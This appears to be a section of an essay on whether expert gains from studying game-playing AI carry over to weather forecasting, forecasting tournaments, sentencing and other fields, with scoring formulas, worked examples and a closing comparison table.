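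Even chess doesn't fully reproduce what happened in Go. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players, including the top 20 from 1985 to 2021. Their moves mostly improved steadily over the period. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet".

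The data cover little time in which such an effect could have appeared. DeepMind released only ten AlphaZero games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, and Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. The best players also had less room to improve. But the most likely reason for the difference is that chess professionals already had very strong engines to learn from, unlike Go professionals before 2017. Experts probably gain less from a new machine if their earlier tools have already taught them a lot.

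Style can also change without a measurable gain in quality. Bilalić and colleagues quote Magnus Carlsen, who said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

### Six premises

An argument from games to another field relies on some or all of these premises:

- People and the machine share a goal, so that what counts as a good result for one also counts for the other.
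- People can score the outcome of a decision quickly.
- Experts can consult the machine freely.
- Experts must still perform without it.
- The rules stay fixed.
- Someone still wants a person to do the task.

Go players could safely copy KataGo's corner moves because KataGo was trained to win, which is also the players' goal. Without a shared goal, growing agreement with the machine is not evidence that decisions are improving. Suppose a hospital buys a system trained to minimise the cost of treatment. Doctors who study with it will probably agree with it increasingly often, and a quality index based on that agreement will rise even if their patients do worse.

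Quick scores let backgammon players test new opening plays and let learners find out which of a machine's answers were wrong. When outcomes take years to appear, experts will tend to follow the machine because of its reputation, and mistaken changes in theory will be harder to reverse. A loss of skill could also go unnoticed for longer.

The improvement among Go professionals depended on access to engines. Korean players in the army, who had none, showed no clear improvement. Beheim describes engines as ubiquitous in serious study elsewhere. In a field where only rich firms can afford the best AI, or where its developer doesn't release it, the gap between experts with access and those without should grow. Access doesn't guarantee use. A 1987 market survey that Gaessler and Piezunka reproduce estimated that 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned a chess computer, and that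 5.7 million didn't want one.

Tournament players kept their skill because they had to play without help. When experts always have AI help, their results may improve while their unaided skill declines, as it may have among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Beginners may never acquire the skill, like the programmers who let an AI assistant write their code.

The rules of Go don't change, so a move that worked in 2019 still works today. But when a law, a disease or a software library changes, memorised answers become outdated, and so does what the machine learned from old data. Understanding then matters more, because a person who knows why an answer was right can tell whether the change affects it. Experts may also contribute more alongside the machine until its developers retrain it.

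Without demand for work done by people, a profession can shrink even if its members have become better at it. In games, spectators provide this demand. In other fields, it may come from a law that requires a person's signature, which protects the job but not necessarily workers' skill.

Some findings depend on few of these premises. TD-Gammon changed backgammon theory before it could beat the best players, and Pelrine learned to defeat a Go engine by studying another program's games. Anyone who can test a machine repeatedly can look for its mistakes, even if nobody wants to watch people do the task.

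### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have worked with computers since the 1950s. A numerical model starts from current observations and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Since the early 1970s, American forecasters have also received Model Output Statistics (MOS), which correct the model's results using past differences between its output and the weather at each place.

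Snellman headed the scientific services of the US National Weather Service's Western Region and supported automation. But in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he warned of a "meteorological cancer" because he saw forecasters putting the computer's guidance into words and going home without using their own knowledge. They had an incentive to follow the guidance, because managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from it and were wrong, but seldom praised those who were right.

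Some managers wanted people to forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to the computer unless something critical happened. Snellman compared this to asking an athlete to perform under pressure "without ever practicing". He also quoted J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map and wondered whether they still gained the same insight.

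Snellman's evidence of declining skill was thin. He pointed to forecasts for Chicago that had become slightly worse over six years, then better for two, and admitted that he would need more information to be confident of the cause. A remedy that his region tried is more informative. From December 1975, it ranked its forecast offices by how much they improved on MOS when predicting rain. The ranking used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened:

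$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of rain and $o_i$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose MOS gives a 30% chance and the forecaster raises it to 50%. If it rains, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25. If it stays dry, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. When the true probability is $q$, the expected squared error is

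$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The forecaster can affect only the first part. The change from 30% to 50% therefore helps, on average, if the true chance of rain is above the midpoint, 40%. Unlike a doctor who overrides a yes-or-no answer, a forecaster can improve the machine's answer by moving it part of the way toward the true chance.

The gap between the forecasters and MOS had been narrowing until the rankings began. That winter, the forecasters issued the region's best rain forecasts yet, and they improved on the guidance for the later forecast periods by more than ever before. The weather or new tools may have contributed, because the comparison is only with earlier winters and there was no group of unranked offices. Snellman credited the top office's success partly to its satellite films. Still, the result suggests that people can remain active when working with a machine if somebody regularly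 measures what they add.

A score can also hide what human forecasters add, because even in a field with fast and objective outcomes, someone has to decide which errors matter. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cloud ceilings below 1,000 feet, which matter to pilots, while MOS predicted only 11%. The official scoring system still rated the two sets of airport forecasts about equal, because it gave little weight to differences in the worst conditions. Snellman considered the human forecasts better for practical use.

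Later measurements covered a much longer period. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined forecasts from an American national centre, mostly using the threat score:

$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

If forecasters correctly predict heavy rain at 30 places, miss it at 40 and wrongly predict it at another 30, their score is 0.30. Correct forecasts of no heavy rain don't count, since they are easy to make on most days.

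Over two decades, the centre's forecasters scored 20–40% higher than two American models at predicting at least an inch of rain during the first forecast day. They scored 5–15% higher than the European Centre's model, which was better than the American ones. One American model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of improvement, it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' current score. But the forecasters had a small advantage in timing, since they issued their forecasts three to seven hours after the models' results arrived.

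Human forecasters didn't beat the best automated forecast, which combined many models, corrected their usual errors and added local detail. It came out only an hour before the human version. In 2012 the two did not differ significantly in accuracy, even for extreme rain. For periods beyond 36 hours, forecasters had relied almost entirely on blending models, so the program was probably doing much of what had made them better than any single model. Baars, Mass and Albright similarly note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that a simple average of statistical forecasts from two or more models had done particularly well against people in contests.

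However, when the forecasters changed a computer's temperature forecast by at least 8°F, they generally made it much more accurate. A large change probably means that the forecaster has seen something specific, such as cloud that the model didn't predict, while a small one may just be habit.

Since then, AI models have learned to predict weather from decades of past conditions, without solving the physical equations. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the European Centre's main physical model on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in about a minute. The European Centre began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA introduced several that December, so by 2026 forecasters could consult AI models alongside the older ones. The figures from Novak and colleagues end in 2012, so they don't measure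 what people add to AI forecasts.

AI models make different mistakes from physical models, and forecasters have to learn them. A model trained to minimise average squared error tends to blur uncertain events. Suppose a storm will bring 40 millimetres of rain to one of two valleys, each equally likely, and none to the other. Forecasting 20 millimetres for both gives the smallest expected squared error, though it is certain to be wrong. A forecaster who understands this will warn both valleys about a possible flood. Newer AI models reduce the problem by producing many separate scenarios.

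The forecaster's knowledge of a model's mistakes also becomes outdated when developers change the model, even though the laws of physics stay the same.

Weather forecasters have a mostly shared goal, fast scores and constant access to model guidance, but they don't have to work without it. Their published forecasts became much more accurate as the models improved, but we can't tell from this whether their own judgement improved. For Go players, we can tell from tournament games, which they play without AI. A weather service could find out by giving forecasters observations from old cases, without the guidance, and scoring their forecasts.

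### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments ask people for the probability of events such as an election result or a ceasefire, and usually score the answers with a rule like the Brier score. In October 2025, superforecasters, the people with the best records, still led ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of people and language models, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

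Even if AI has caught up since then, people haven't had years to learn from a clearly superior forecaster, as they have in Go. Most of the existing evidence is about people using AI as an assistant. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of 991 participants a language model to consult while they made forecasts. These participants were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. This held even for an assistant that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident, so part of the benefit may have come from thinking longer or seeing more information. The experiment doesn't show that participants became better at forecasting without the assistant.

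Measuring such learning would take a long time. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score improves by 0.02, while the measured difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $N$ questions, the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{N}$, so the improvement is twice the standard error only after about 400 questions. Many of those questions take months to resolve, whereas a Go player can have KataGo score 400 moves in an evening.

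A forecaster could compare each answer with an AI's immediately, but that is useful only if the AI is clearly better. If the two are about equally good, moving towards the AI's answer may be a mistake. It can also make groups worse, because tournaments and companies often average many forecasts so that individual errors cancel out. If $n$ forecasters have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the average error is

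$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten people and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average forecast is $0.28\sigma^2$. Suppose they all start consulting the same AI, which reduces each person's error variance by 30% but raises the correlation to 0.6. The variance of the average rises to $0.7 \times 0.64\sigma^2$, or about $0.45\sigma^2$, so the group's forecast gets worse even though each person's forecast improves.

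Convergence is more harmful when people's forecasts are averaged than in a Go tournament, where nobody averages the players' moves. Organisers could limit the harm by collecting each person's forecast before the forecaster sees the AI's, then including the AI's forecast in the average only once.

### When nobody can keep score

US federal law requires judges to consider several aims when sentencing an offender, including just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public, and the offender's need for training or treatment. These aims can conflict. A long sentence may protect the public while it lasts but make it harder for the offender to find honest work afterwards. Two judges can agree on every fact and still choose different sentences because they weigh these aims differently.

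People can say that a machine is better than the experts only if they agree on what a better result is, and in sentencing they don't. A developer can avoid the disagreement by choosing one outcome to predict, usually whether the offender will be arrested again. The machine may well predict this more accurately than judges do, but predicting an arrest is a different task from choosing a just sentence. An arrest is also different from a crime, since it depends on where the police look.

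Even for this narrower task, much of the evidence is missing. Suppose a judge gives probation to 700 of 1,000 offenders and sends the other 300 to prison. A program would also have imprisoned 300, including 100 whom the judge put on probation. Of those 100, 40 committed another crime within a year. In their place, the program would have put on probation 100 people whom the judge imprisoned. Nobody knows how many of them would have committed a crime that year, because they were in prison. The program's choices would have prevented crimes if that number is below 40 and caused some if it is above 40.

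People also disagree about which predictions are fair. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 200 will be arrested again. A program labels some people in each group as high-risk:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, arrested again | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high-risk | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) |

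In both groups, 60% of the people who receive the label are arrested again, so it is equally reliable. But a person who will not be arrested again is four times as likely to receive it in the first group as in the second. As long as the groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect program can't make the label equally reliable and also produce equal rates of both kinds of error. More computing power wouldn't settle which of these the program should equalise.

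One could instead train a program on past sentencing decisions and score it by how often it agrees with judges. That score would measure imitation, so a wiser sentence than the one the judge chose would count as a mistake.

Some findings from games could still hold in courts. Judges who see the same AI recommendations would probably give more similar sentences. That has some value, because similar cases deserve similar treatment, but any mistake in the recommendations would spread to every court that uses them. There is less reason to expect judges to make better decisions after studying with the program, since they would rarely learn which of its recommendations were right. Unlike players, judges also have no score that would fall if they stopped weighing cases carefully themselves.

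Business strategy has similar problems. A company decides once whether to buy a rival, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Its owners may judge the decision by next year's profit, by the company's value in ten years, or by whether it survives a recession. Practising against a simulated rival can still help an executive notice possible responses, but doing well in the simulation means little if the designers' assumptions about the rival's behaviour are wrong.

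Some parts of such work can still meet the premises. An auction for mobile bandwidth has written rules, a limited set of bids and a clear result, so training with AI should transfer more easily to bidding than to deciding whether the company needs the bandwidth. In court, a program can check the arithmetic in a criminal sentence or find similar past cases, and people can verify both. It is clear what it means for AI to exceed experts at these tasks, but not at the whole job.

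### Six fields compared

The ratings below are judgements about normal practice in late 2026. They could change, because people can alter some of the conditions behind them. For example, a hospital that regularly has doctors diagnose without AI would be rated closer to Go on unaided performance.

| Field | Shared goal | Quick score | Free access | Must perform without it | Fixed rules | Demand for people |
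|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes: both aim to win | Yes: games end within hours or days | Yes: strong engines are free | Yes: official games ban engines | Yes: the rules barely change | Yes: spectators want human contests |
| Diagnosis | Mostly: both aim to be right, but must weigh missed disease against false alarms | Partly: some tests take days, and some cases stay uncertain | Partly: hospitals must buy and approve systems | Rarely: the AI usually stays on | Partly: diseases and equipment change | Partly: law and patients' preferences, for now |
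| Mathematics | Partly: both seek valid proofs, but people also want to understand them | Partly: Lean checks proofs quickly, but not their importance | Partly: some leading models remain unreleased | Partly: in exams, but not in research | Yes: a valid proof stays valid | Partly: people still choose problems, explain and teach |
| Programming | Partly: both aim for working code, but its users may disagree about what it should do | Partly: tests take seconds, but design flaws can take years to appear | Mostly: many tools are cheap, but the best cost more | Rarely: mainly in exams and contests | No: libraries and requirements change | Weak: customers want the software, whoever writes it |
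| Weather | Mostly: both aim for accuracy, but users care about different errors | Yes: the weather arrives within hours or days | Yes: forecasters receive guidance every day | No: guidance is part of the job | Mostly: physics is fixed, but climate and models change | Partly: people still interpret forecasts and issue warnings |
| Sentencing | No: the aims of punishment conflict | No: nobody sees the result of the other sentence | Partly: courts decide which tools judges may use | Partly: judges must decide, but may see a risk score | No: laws and policies change | Yes: the law requires a judge |
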